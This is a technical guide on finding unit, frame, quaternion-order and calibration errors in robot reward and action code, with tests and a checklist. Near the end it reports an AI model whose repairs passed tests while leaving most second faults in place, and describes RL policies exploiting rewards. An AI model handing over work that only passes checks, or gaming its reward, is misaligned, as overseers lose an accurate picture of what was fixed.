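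Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, examined 2,787 posts and identified 48 types of fault, none described as a unit error either. The closest types are missing or unsuitable scaling of rewards, observations and actions, and some of these faults could be unrecognised unit errors. If a height error is in centimetres instead of metres, the developer sees one term dominate the reward, and the obvious response is to rescale that term. Both surveys also depend on people noticing a fault and writing about it, which is less likely when the program runs without an error message.

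A team could get direct evidence by borrowing another idea from Thomas and colleagues, whose tool deliberately puts faults into a working program to see whether its tests detect them. The team could test a unit checker the same way by taking a working reward function, changing a metre to a centimetre in one place and a radian to a degree in another, and counting how many of the changes the checker rejects.

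The existing analysers would not be easy to apply to reward code. They work on C++ (SA4U also handles C), while most reward code is in Python. By default, Phriky-Units and Phys report an inconsistency only when every unit in the expression is known, and they treat the unit of a bare constant as unknown. In a typical reward, every term is multiplied by a bare weight, so neither tool would report an inconsistency in the sum.

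SA4U's use of simulation is more promising, because training already runs in a simulator that tracks the robot's true height and speed. If a variable in the reward code is always 100 times the simulated height in metres, it is in centimetres, even if the code declares it as metres. This comparison would expose the wrong declaration, whereas an ordinary unit check assumes declarations are correct.

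### The cost of writing units down

The usual objection to declaring units is that it takes too much work. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) reports that scientific Fortran programs have about one variable for every ten lines of code, so a 10,000-line program has around 1,000 variables that might need a unit. Type inference reduced the declarations needed by about 80% in a collection of small programs. The same reduction would leave about 200 declarations in the 10,000-line program.

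The time per declaration comes from an experiment on robot code. Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (*Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, 2018) recruited 71 people with programming experience through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw short pieces of ROS code with one variable highlighted and chose its unit from 21 options. Some questions came with a suggested answer and a warning that it might be wrong.

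| Suggestion | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Correct | 73% |
| Incorrect | 28% |

A correct answer without a suggestion took 136 seconds on average. At that rate, 1,000 variables would take 38 hours and 200 would take 7.6 hours.

The low accuracy is more worrying than the time, especially for a walking robot. Two of the hardest variables were angles in radians, which participants got wrong in 10 of 12 attempts without a suggestion. They got a torque wrong in five of six attempts. Experience with robotics made no significant difference. A later version of the study, with 97 people, again found an accuracy of 51%.

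A sceptic could conclude that declaring units takes a lot of work and that half the declarations will be wrong, so the checker will raise false alarms and miss real errors. Unit errors may also be too rare to justify the effort, because Phriky-Units found inconsistencies in only 6% of repositories. Most of the new bugs that Taylor and colleagues found spanned several functions, which leads them to suggest that simple manual tests already expose most errors within a single function.

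Part of the answer is that the participants were working on unfamiliar code. Someone who wrote a reward function usually knows whether a height is in metres, and can look up a motor's torque in its data sheet. Ore and colleagues expect that trained developers or the people who wrote the code would do better. But a programmer who copies a reward from another library is in much the same position as the participants.

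A reward and an action specification also need far fewer declarations than a whole program. The Lite3's reward has fourteen terms and fourteen weights. The measurements, targets and tolerances, the standing pose, the two gains and the control period might bring the total to 50 numbers. At 136 seconds each, declaring them would take just under two hours, about half the length of the four-hour training run that Yang and colleagues report.

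The argument from manual testing is also weaker for learned controllers. A drone that misjudges its altitude by a factor of 100 will probably fail a test flight, but a robot trained with a faulty reward may still walk, though less well than it could have, and nobody can tell from watching the robot which number was wrong.

Suggestions could reduce the work further if they are good enough. If a fraction p of suggestions is correct, the table implies an average accuracy of

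73p + 28(1 − p) per cent

This is higher than 51% only if p is above about 0.51, which agrees with Ore and colleagues' advice to suggest a unit only when the tool is more than 50% confident. If 88% of the suggestions were correct, as with the units from Phys, accuracy would be about 68%.

A language model could supply the suggestions. The participants relied mainly on variable names and on reasoning about the arithmetic, and a model can use both, along with the rest of the codebase and the documentation. But the experiment's wrong suggestions were random, so many must have looked absurd. A model's mistakes are likely to be plausible, such as N·m for a motor constant that the manufacturer gives in N·cm, so a reviewer may accept them more often. The reviewer could check each unit if the model were asked to cite the line or data sheet behind it.

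### Units in comments

Writing units in comments avoids some of the complaints about unit libraries, because the code itself doesn't change. In the Fortran tool of Danish and colleagues, a declaration looks like this:

`!= unit metre / sec :: v0`

The tool can suggest which variables to declare, and it writes the units it infers into the program as further comments. It also saves those units for each module, so it can check a large program one module at a time.

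Robot simulators already have some of the comments that such a tool would need. Isaac Lab gives units for some of its functions. Under the design conventions of the Newton physics engine, developers should document the units of every array. One example in the conventions gives the units of a velocity array as "[m/s, rad/s]", the first for linear velocities and the second for rotation rates.

A checker could read much of this, but not all. Another example describes joint forces as "[N or N·m]", because a sliding joint has a force and a rotating joint has a torque. The checker would need the type of each joint, or a unit-polymorphic definition such as joules per unit of joint position. The same conventions show a density and a contact stiffness without units, so somebody would have to add them. Existing comments can also be wrong, like Isaac Lab's unit for linear stiffness, although a checker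 that read them would catch that mistake.

### Rescaling the reward

A team that wants to test a Python reward function without adopting any of these tools can use the scaling result directly, since a reward that is a pure number should have the same value in metres and in centimetres. The test has four steps:

1. Record some states from training in which every reward term is active.
2. List the unit of every number the reward uses, including targets, tolerances, thresholds and weights.
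3. Convert each number from metres to centimetres. This multiplies a speed by 100 and an area by 10,000, and divides a weight in s²/m² by 10,000.
4. Compute the reward again from the converted numbers. It should match the original, apart from rounding.

An example reward has two terms, one for tracking the commanded velocity and one that penalises vertical velocity with the Lite3's weight of −2.0. The correct version divides the squared tracking error e² by the squared tolerance σ², while the faulty version divides it by σ. This mistake comes from copying Isaac Lab's `std` into LeggedGym-Ex's `tracking_sigma`.

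| | In metres | In centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error e | 0.25 m/s | 25 cm/s |
| Tolerance σ | 0.5 m/s | 50 cm/s |
| Vertical velocity v_z | 0.1 m/s | 10 cm/s |
| Weight w | −2.0 s²/m² | −0.0002 s²/cm² |
| Correct: exp(−e²/σ²) + w·v_z² | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Faulty: exp(−e²/σ) + w·v_z² | 0.862 | −0.020 |

The correct reward passes. The faulty one fails by a wide margin, although its value in metres, 0.862, looks perfectly reasonable.

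How strict the test is depends on which numbers the programmer converts. Suppose the program compares an error of 0.25 m/s with a tolerance correctly labelled 50 cm/s, without converting either. The tracking term is then almost exactly 1. In a unit-level check, the programmer converts only the numbers in metres. The error becomes 25 and the tolerance stays at 50, so the term drops to 0.779 and the test exposes the mistake. In a dimension-only check, the programmer multiplies every length by 100, whatever its unit. The error becomes 25 and the tolerance becomes 5,000, so the term stays the same and the test misses the mistake.

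Like a type checker, the test depends on the programmer declaring units honestly. A weight with no declared unit stays the same in step 3, so even a correct reward fails. If the programmer works out the weight's unit from the term it multiplies, the test always passes, for the same reason that a type check can't catch errors in a term when the weight's unit is inferred.

Unlike a static check, the test only covers the states in the recording. When the robot is standing still, v_z is zero, so a wrong weight makes no difference. A unitless cap of 1 on a height error has no effect if the error is 0.005 m, because the same error in centimetres, 0.5, is also below the cap. A few thousand states from different stages of training should exercise most of the code, and recomputing the reward for them takes very little time.

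The programmer can repeat the test with other units. Converting seconds to milliseconds would expose a one-off penalty for falling that the framework has multiplied by Δt. Converting radians to degrees needs more care, because a correct program also fails the test if it passes the converted angle straight to a sine function. When the test is applied to the code that turns actions into torques, the output should change by a known factor instead of staying the same. With lengths in centimetres, every torque should be 10,000 times larger, because the unit of torque includes length squared.

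In Isaac Lab, a reward function reads the robot's state from an environment object, so the test needs a stand-in object that holds the converted values. Writing one is probably the largest part of the work.

### Which check to use where

| Option | What the programmer writes | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| F# | the program in F#, with units on inputs and constants | units | before the program runs |
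| Boost.Units, for C++ | a unit type for each variable | units | before the program runs |
| saiunit, for JAX | units on values and function inputs | dimensions, or units in strict mode | at run time |
| Phriky-Units and Phys, for C++ with ROS | nothing | dimensions | before the program runs |
| SA4U, for C and C++ | nothing, once someone has connected the simulator | units and frames | after a simulated run |
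| Comments, for Fortran | units for some variables | units | before the program runs |
| Scaling test, for any language | a list of units for the numbers in the reward | units or dimensions | at run time, on recorded states |

For a reward written in Python, the scaling test is the easiest check to start with. It needs no new library, and a type checker would later need the same list of units. The list can go in the file that holds the acceptable torques, speeds and tolerances, so that whoever reviews one sees changes to the other.

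The C++ code that turns actions into torque is a better candidate for Boost.Units because it is short and runs on the real robot, where a wrong stiffness can do damage. If the robot also has older ROS code, running Phriky-Units on it is quick. The tool processes about 150 lines a second on a 2015 laptop, so a 10,000-line program takes just over a minute.

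## Errors that pass every unit check, and the tests that find them

A robot's reward and action code can have consistent units and still make the robot move the wrong way. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues, 2024) sorted 228 questions from a forum for ROS developers into 50 kinds of problem, only one of which was mismatched physical units. Existing tools addressed 23 of the 50, and no tool addressed timing.

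Except where noted, the errors below pass both a dimension-only check and a unit-level check. Finding them requires a test that runs the code or moves the robot.

### A reversed joint and a shifted zero

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning, changed how it calibrates two small robot arms, the SO-100 and SO-101. According to Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility*, joint positions used to be in degrees and now run from −100 to 100. The zero position moved from the arm stretched out horizontally to the middle of each joint's range, and one joint changed direction. With the new software set to degrees, two joints of an old recording convert like this:

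shoulder_new = −(shoulder_old − 90°)

elbow_new = elbow_old − 90°

A unit-level check catches the switch from degrees to the new scale if the programmer has declared both as units. It can't catch the other two changes, because an angle in degrees is still in degrees after someone shifts or reverses it.

Suppose a policy trained on old recordings moves the shoulder from 60° to 70°. In the new calibration, the same movement runs from 30° to 20°. Without the conversion, the arm starts 30° away from where it should be and then moves in the wrong direction. The two calibrations agree at 45°, so someone who checked the shoulder only at that angle would find nothing wrong.

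The policy's observations also need converting, in the opposite direction. The same formula works both ways for the shoulder, but for the elbow the program has to add 90° to the measured angle before the network receives it. Reusing the output formula, which subtracts 90°, would make the elbow observation wrong by 180°.

Labelling the two calibrations, like labelling normalisation statistics, would let a checker reject an unconverted angle. The checker still couldn't detect a wrong sign in the conversion function.

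Hugging Face recommends replaying a recorded episode first. The program sends the recorded actions to the arm, and the operator checks whether the arm repeats the recorded movement. The replay doesn't use the neural network, so a wrong movement points to the conversion, the calibration or the hardware. Once the arm repeats the movement, the programmer puts the same conversion into the program that runs the policy.

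A replay tests only the actions. To test the observations as well, the program can log the measured angles during the replay, convert them to the old calibration and compare them with the angles in the recording. An elbow angle that is off by 180° would be obvious.

### Velocities in the wrong frame of reference

The three numbers in a velocity depend on the axes used to measure it. According to *Conventions*, a documentation page for the Newton physics engine, the physics engine MuJoCo gives the angular velocity of a free body, such as a robot's trunk, along the body's own axes, while Isaac Lab gives it along the world's axes.

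Suppose a robot is pitched nose-down by 30° while it turns at 1 rad/s about the vertical. Its angular velocity is (0, 0, 1) rad/s along the world's axes, but (−0.5, 0, 0.87) rad/s along its own forward, left and up axes. If the robot were level, both would be (0, 0, 1) rad/s, so confusing the two sets of axes would have no effect while it turned on flat ground, and the error would appear only once it tilted.

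Linear velocity causes similar trouble in a reward. A command such as "forward at 1 m/s" is relative to the robot, but suppose the reward compares it with the robot's velocity along the world's axes. If the robot obeys perfectly while facing along the world's x-axis, the tracking term of Han and colleagues is 1. If it obeys perfectly while facing 90° to the left, the reward compares (1, 0) with (0, 1). The squared error is then 2 m²/s², and the term drops to exp(−8), or about 0.0003.

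A body's linear velocity also depends on the reference point. Most of Newton's solvers report the velocity of the centre of mass, but its Featherstone solver reports the velocity of an imaginary point attached to the body and located at the world's origin. A robot turning on the spot at 1 rad/s, 10 m from the origin, has a linear velocity of zero by the first convention and 10 m/s by the second.

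*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) describes the nearest equivalent of a unit check for frames. It is a static analyser for C++ programs built on ROS that gives each position or velocity a frame type, which records the frame's name, parent, origin and axis directions. Two values can be added only if they have the same frame type. A transform from the camera frame to the map frame accepts only values in the camera frame and returns values in the map frame.

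PhysFrame infers these types from the frame names in the code, from constant rotation matrices and from ROS conventions. In one program, a mapping library used axes that pointed right, down and forward, whereas ROS uses forward, left and up. The programmer converted from the ROS axes to the library's but forgot to convert back. PhysFrame multiplied the rotation matrices, found that the resulting axes pointed right, down and forward, and reported an error.

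PhysFrame reported 190 problems in 180 ROS projects, and 154 of the reported problems (81%) were genuine. Most of these were bookkeeping errors. In 100 cases the programmer had left out the name of a frame, and in 29 a transform's name had its two frames in the wrong order. Only eight were incorrect transforms like the one in the mapping program. Kate and colleagues reported 52 of the problems to developers and received 18 responses. In 15 of those cases, the developers accepted or fixed the problem.

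The tool can miss errors and flag correct code, partly because it can infer a rotation's purpose incorrectly. Kate and colleagues think a language in which programmers declared their coordinate frames could avoid both problems. Reward code would need such declarations anyway, because its arrays seldom contain frame names that a tool could use. The drone tool SA4U gets some of this information from a simulator.

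A rotation test needs no declarations. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) describes a generator that inserts known faults into a simulated robot's navigation software to test whether AI systems can repair them. One of its tests runs a mission twice, the second time with the whole world shifted and rotated. It then undoes the shift and rotation on the second path and requires the two paths to match within 0.02 m.

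The same idea works for a reward and complements the scaling test. The programmer takes recorded states, rotates every position, velocity and orientation by 90° about the vertical, and computes the reward again. A correct walking reward doesn't change, but the faulty tracking term falls from 1 to 0.0003. The recording should include a robot that rolls and pitches, because the rotation doesn't change an angular velocity about the vertical.

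This test misses errors that turn with the robot. If the software has the wrong axes for a body-mounted sensor, for example, the readings are equally wrong in both runs. Pushing the robot forward by hand can reveal this error by showing which reading changes, and in which direction.

### The right numbers in the wrong order

Simulators usually store an orientation as a quaternion, which is four numbers (w, x, y and z) whose squares add up to 1. Some programs put w first and others put it last. Isaac Lab put it first until version 3.0, which puts it last to match the physics engines it runs on.

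(1, 0, 0, 0) means no rotation in the old order but half a turn about the x-axis in the new one, so a robot with an old configuration starts upside down. All four numbers are unitless, and their squares add up to 1 in either order.

Documentation is unreliable on quaternion order. Newton's documentation still lists the old order for Isaac Lab. For USD, the scene file format, it puts w last, while an older NVIDIA page puts w first.

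Isaac Lab includes a tool that searches source code for groups of four numbers whose squares add up to 1 and guesses which are in the old order. It can't always tell, because (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707) is a quarter turn about the vertical in the old order and a quarter turn about the x-axis in the new one. A second tool warns at run time whenever the program reads a quaternion from the simulator as a PyTorch tensor. It gives the line number, but the programmer has to work out which order that line expects.

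A record with fields named w, x, y and z prevents the error within a program, because the code refers to each number by name. The order still matters wherever the program reads four unlabeled numbers from a file.

Lists of joints have the same problem. According to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, the older simulator, Isaac Gym, lists joints depth-first, following one limb to its end before starting the next. Isaac Sim lists them breadth-first, starting with all the joints nearest the body. On a four-legged robot, the second number would be the second joint of the first leg in Isaac Gym, but the first joint of another leg in Isaac Sim. To run an Isaac Gym policy in Isaac Sim, the programmer has to put the joints in the observation into Isaac Gym's order, then put the policy's actions back into Isaac Sim's order.

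The simplest test is to move one joint at a time. The program adds 0.1 rad to one joint's target and checks that the joint with that name moves about 0.1 rad in the expected direction. This finds swapped joints, reversed joints, and degrees used in place of radians. Matching joints by name is safer than relying on their order, and Isaac Lab's export file already includes the names.

### Different quantities with the same unit

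Isaac Lab 3.0 has two sensors that report linear acceleration in m/s². According to Isaac Lab, `Pva` leaves gravity out, while `Imu` includes it, as a real accelerometer does. For a robot standing still, `Pva` reports zero and `Imu` reports 9.81 m/s² upwards. Before weighting, a penalty on squared acceleration would be zero with `Pva` and 96 m²/s⁴ with `Imu`. The sensors are easier to confuse because `Pva` was called `Imu` before version 3.0.

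Squared distance and position variance are another such pair. Suppose a robot's body is 5 cm too low, and its height estimate has a standard deviation of 2 cm. The squared error is 0.0025 m² and the variance is 0.0004 m². A program that used the variance in the height penalty would penalise uncertainty in the height estimate, regardless of how low the robot stood.

A third pair, joint stiffness and torque, shares a unit only if the checker treats the radian as a pure number. If a programmer then forgets to multiply a stiffness of 40 N·m/rad by the angle error of 0.1 rad, the motor gets 40 N·m instead of 4 N·m. Declaring the radian as a unit is enough to catch this mistake, but the other two pairs need named quantities of the kind McKeever proposes.

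Without named types, the programmer can test a state whose correct values are easy to predict. For a robot standing still at its target height, every velocity and the height penalty should be zero, and the accelerometer should read either zero or 9.81 m/s², depending on which quantity the program needs. Repeating the test with the body 5 cm lower should change the height penalty and little else.

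### Constants with the right unit and the wrong size

One of Dan's inserted faults changes the heading gain, which controls how hard the robot steers back towards its route, from 2.0 to 0.2. The unit is still right, but the robot turns sluggishly and fails 6 of 21 test missions.

Another fault deletes a speed cap, so the robot no longer slows down while it turns. This fault alone causes no mission failures, because a robot with the correct gain turns quickly. When the gain is also wrong, 16 missions fail.

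When Dan gave this program to Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, it restored the gain and passed every test, but left out the speed cap. In the main set of 50 programs with two faults each, 49 of its repairs passed all the tests, but only 17 of those removed both faults. The others left 32 faults, 18 of which were configuration constants whose correct values weren't in the documentation. Leaving such a constant unchanged is reasonable when the robot already drives correctly, but the next change to the software may expose the fault.

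A written record of the intended values is therefore useful even if the robot passes its tests. For a reward, this record can be the file of acceptable torques, speeds and tolerances. The programmer sets each quantity to its acceptable value and looks at the resulting weighted term. For example, the Lite3's torque penalty is −0.009 at 30 N·m. If someone typed the weight as −10⁻³ instead of −10⁻⁵, the penalty would be −0.9, which would nearly cancel the reward for perfect tracking.

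A test can easily catch a wrong sign, such as a positive weight on vertical velocity, by comparing the rewards for two states when one is clearly better. For example, a steady robot should score higher than a bouncing one.

Some unit errors are also hard to find by watching the robot. In another of Dan's faults, the watchdog, which stops the motors when commands stop arriving, compares a time in microseconds with a wrongly scaled threshold. The robot can drive normally until its connection fails. A unit-level check would find this error without anyone having to cut the connection, if both times had declared units.

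### A correctly typed reward that the robot exploits

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes two failures in training a simulated humanoid that had nothing to do with units. In the first, the robot crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. The velocity-tracking term was the usual exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the velocity error and σ is a tolerance of 0.5 m/s. The term passes a unit check, but a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still received 85% of that term's maximum reward.

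The reward curve is flat near zero. A small drift e loses the robot about e²/σ², so drifting at a few centimetres per second barely lowers the reward. Bora suggests that a robot may find it easier to balance while stepping slightly forward. If this benefit is worth 0.5 for each m/s of drift, a robot drifting at 0.06 m/s gains 0.03 and loses 0.014, so it does better by creeping forward than by staying in place.

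Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed that applies only when the command is zero. At 0.06 m/s the penalty is 0.09, more than the robot gains in this example. On Bora's robot, the penalty reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The coefficient 1.5 has units of s/m, so the new term passes the unit check, as the old reward did.

The second failure came from a missing reward term. Bora had removed the penalty on waist rotation for rough terrain, following the configuration of a different robot. The humanoid then always walked with its waist twisted to the 45° limit. This policy's training statistics looked better than the corrected policy's, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%. A unit check could not catch this error, because no remaining reward term involved the waist.

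The fix was to add a target waist angle q* and a reward of exp(−(q − q*)²/0.2²), where q is the waist angle. Both angles and the 0.2 are in radians, so this term is correctly typed too.

Such failures are common enough that *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found solutions their developers didn't expect. In one, a robot claw only appeared to grasp an object. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log measures of the real task separately from the training reward. For Bora's robot, developers could log the share of time each joint spends at its limit and the distance the robot travels in the ten seconds after a command to stand still. A drift of 0.2 m/s would move it 2 m in that time.

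A badly chosen measure can also hide the failure. Bora's training program made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 rad. The average was 0.06 to 0.07 rad, even though the hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59° (1.03 rad). Averaged over ten joints, a miss of that size during 30% of the movement adds only 0.03 rad. Bora recommends using the largest error instead and testing directly whether the foot left the ground.

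The timing of pushes can mislead in the same way. In Bora's first push test, all the simulated robots started together, so each push reached them at the same point in their stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50%. When the pushes came at random times and from four directions, 0.5 m/s knocked over 3% of walking robots and 2.0 m/s knocked over 47%.

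### Checking recorded demonstrations

A policy that learns from demonstrations may have no reward to test, so the recordings need tests of their own. The team behind *MachEmbodied-U0* runs three checks on each episode and discards the whole episode if it fails any of them:

- **Jumps.** The program divides each channel, such as one joint's angle, by the width of its usual range (from the 1st to the 99th percentile). It then flags sudden departures from a smoothed version of the signal.
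- **Agreement between command and movement.** The program estimates the delay between commands and the robot's response, lines the two up, and measures how often they change in the same direction. It also flags a robot that stays still while its commands change.
- **Physical bounds.** The program compares the raw values with limits that a person has reviewed for each channel.

These checks are meant to find damaged recordings, but they also catch some unit errors where data enters the training program. The table shows how they would handle different errors. Except in the third row, the errors are in a joint angle and affect the whole dataset.

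| Error | Jumps | Agreement | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees in a field for radians | misses | misses | catches most |
| Radians in a field for degrees | misses | misses | misses |
| Unit changes partway through an episode | usually catches | misses | catches if the values become too large |
| Commands reversed, measurements correct | misses | catches | catches only near the limits |
| Commands and measurements both reversed | misses | misses | catches only near the limits |
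| Two joints swapped in the commands only | misses | catches unless they move together | catches if their ranges differ |

The jump check misses a constant unit error because the channel's range scales by the same factor as its values. The agreement check misses it too, because it ignores the size of a movement. The bounds check can catch the error, but mainly when it makes values too large. A 45° angle entered as 45 in a field limited to ±2.6 rad fails, but the same angle entered as 0.79 rad in a field limited to ±150° passes as 0.79°.

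The checks also skip grippers, because their open and close values don't form a smooth movement. The checks therefore can't find a reversed gripper scale, an error the team has to avoid in its own conversions.

A straight-line fit would find more errors. If the actions are target angles, the programmer can plot the measured angle against the commanded one, after allowing for the delay, and fit

measured = slope × commanded + offset

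The slope should be close to 1 and the offset close to 0. A slope of −1 means one side is reversed. A slope of 57.3 or 0.017 means one side is in degrees and the other in radians. An offset of 90° suggests a calibration change like LeRobot's. Small offsets are normal because a joint sags slightly under load.

The fit cannot detect an error that the commands and measurements share. A dataset recorded entirely with LeRobot's old calibration would pass, so the replay on the actual arm is still necessary.

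### A checklist, in working order

Each step below is cheaper or safer than the ones after it.

1. **Declare the units.** List every measurement, target, tolerance, threshold, weight and gain with its unit, and take the unit from a data sheet or specification. Next to it, note the frame, the zero position, the positive direction and the order of any list.
2. **Run the unit check.** Use a type checker where the language has one and the scaling test elsewhere. Use a unit-level check, with degrees and radians labelled.
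3. **Rotate the recorded states.** A walking reward should stay the same when the whole world turns about the vertical.
4. **Compute the reward for known states.** Include a robot that stands still, one that is 5 cm too low and one that bounces. Check the size and sign of each term.
5. **Check the files.** Run the data checks and the straight-line fit on demonstrations. Confirm that the policy and the robot's program use identical normalisation statistics.
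6. **Train, then measure the outcome.** Record drift, time at joint limits and the largest errors separately from the reward. Turn off the random variation that training adds to the actions, because it can make a policy look better than it is.
7. **Read the real sensors with the motors off.** Hang the robot from a stand. Tilt it, push it and bend each joint by hand, and check that the right number changes in the right direction.
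8. **Move one joint at a time.** Set a low torque limit and change each target by 0.1 rad.
9. **Test the stop.** Cut the connection while a joint is moving slowly and check that the motors stop within the specified time.
10. **Replay a recorded episode slowly.** If the actions are target positions, play them at half speed. If they are velocities, halve the values as well, or each joint will travel twice as far as in the recording.
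11. **Run the policy slowly.** Keep the robot on a tether, with someone at the emergency stop. Command a low walking speed, such as 0.1 m/s, and leave the control period alone, because the policy learned with a fixed time between decisions.
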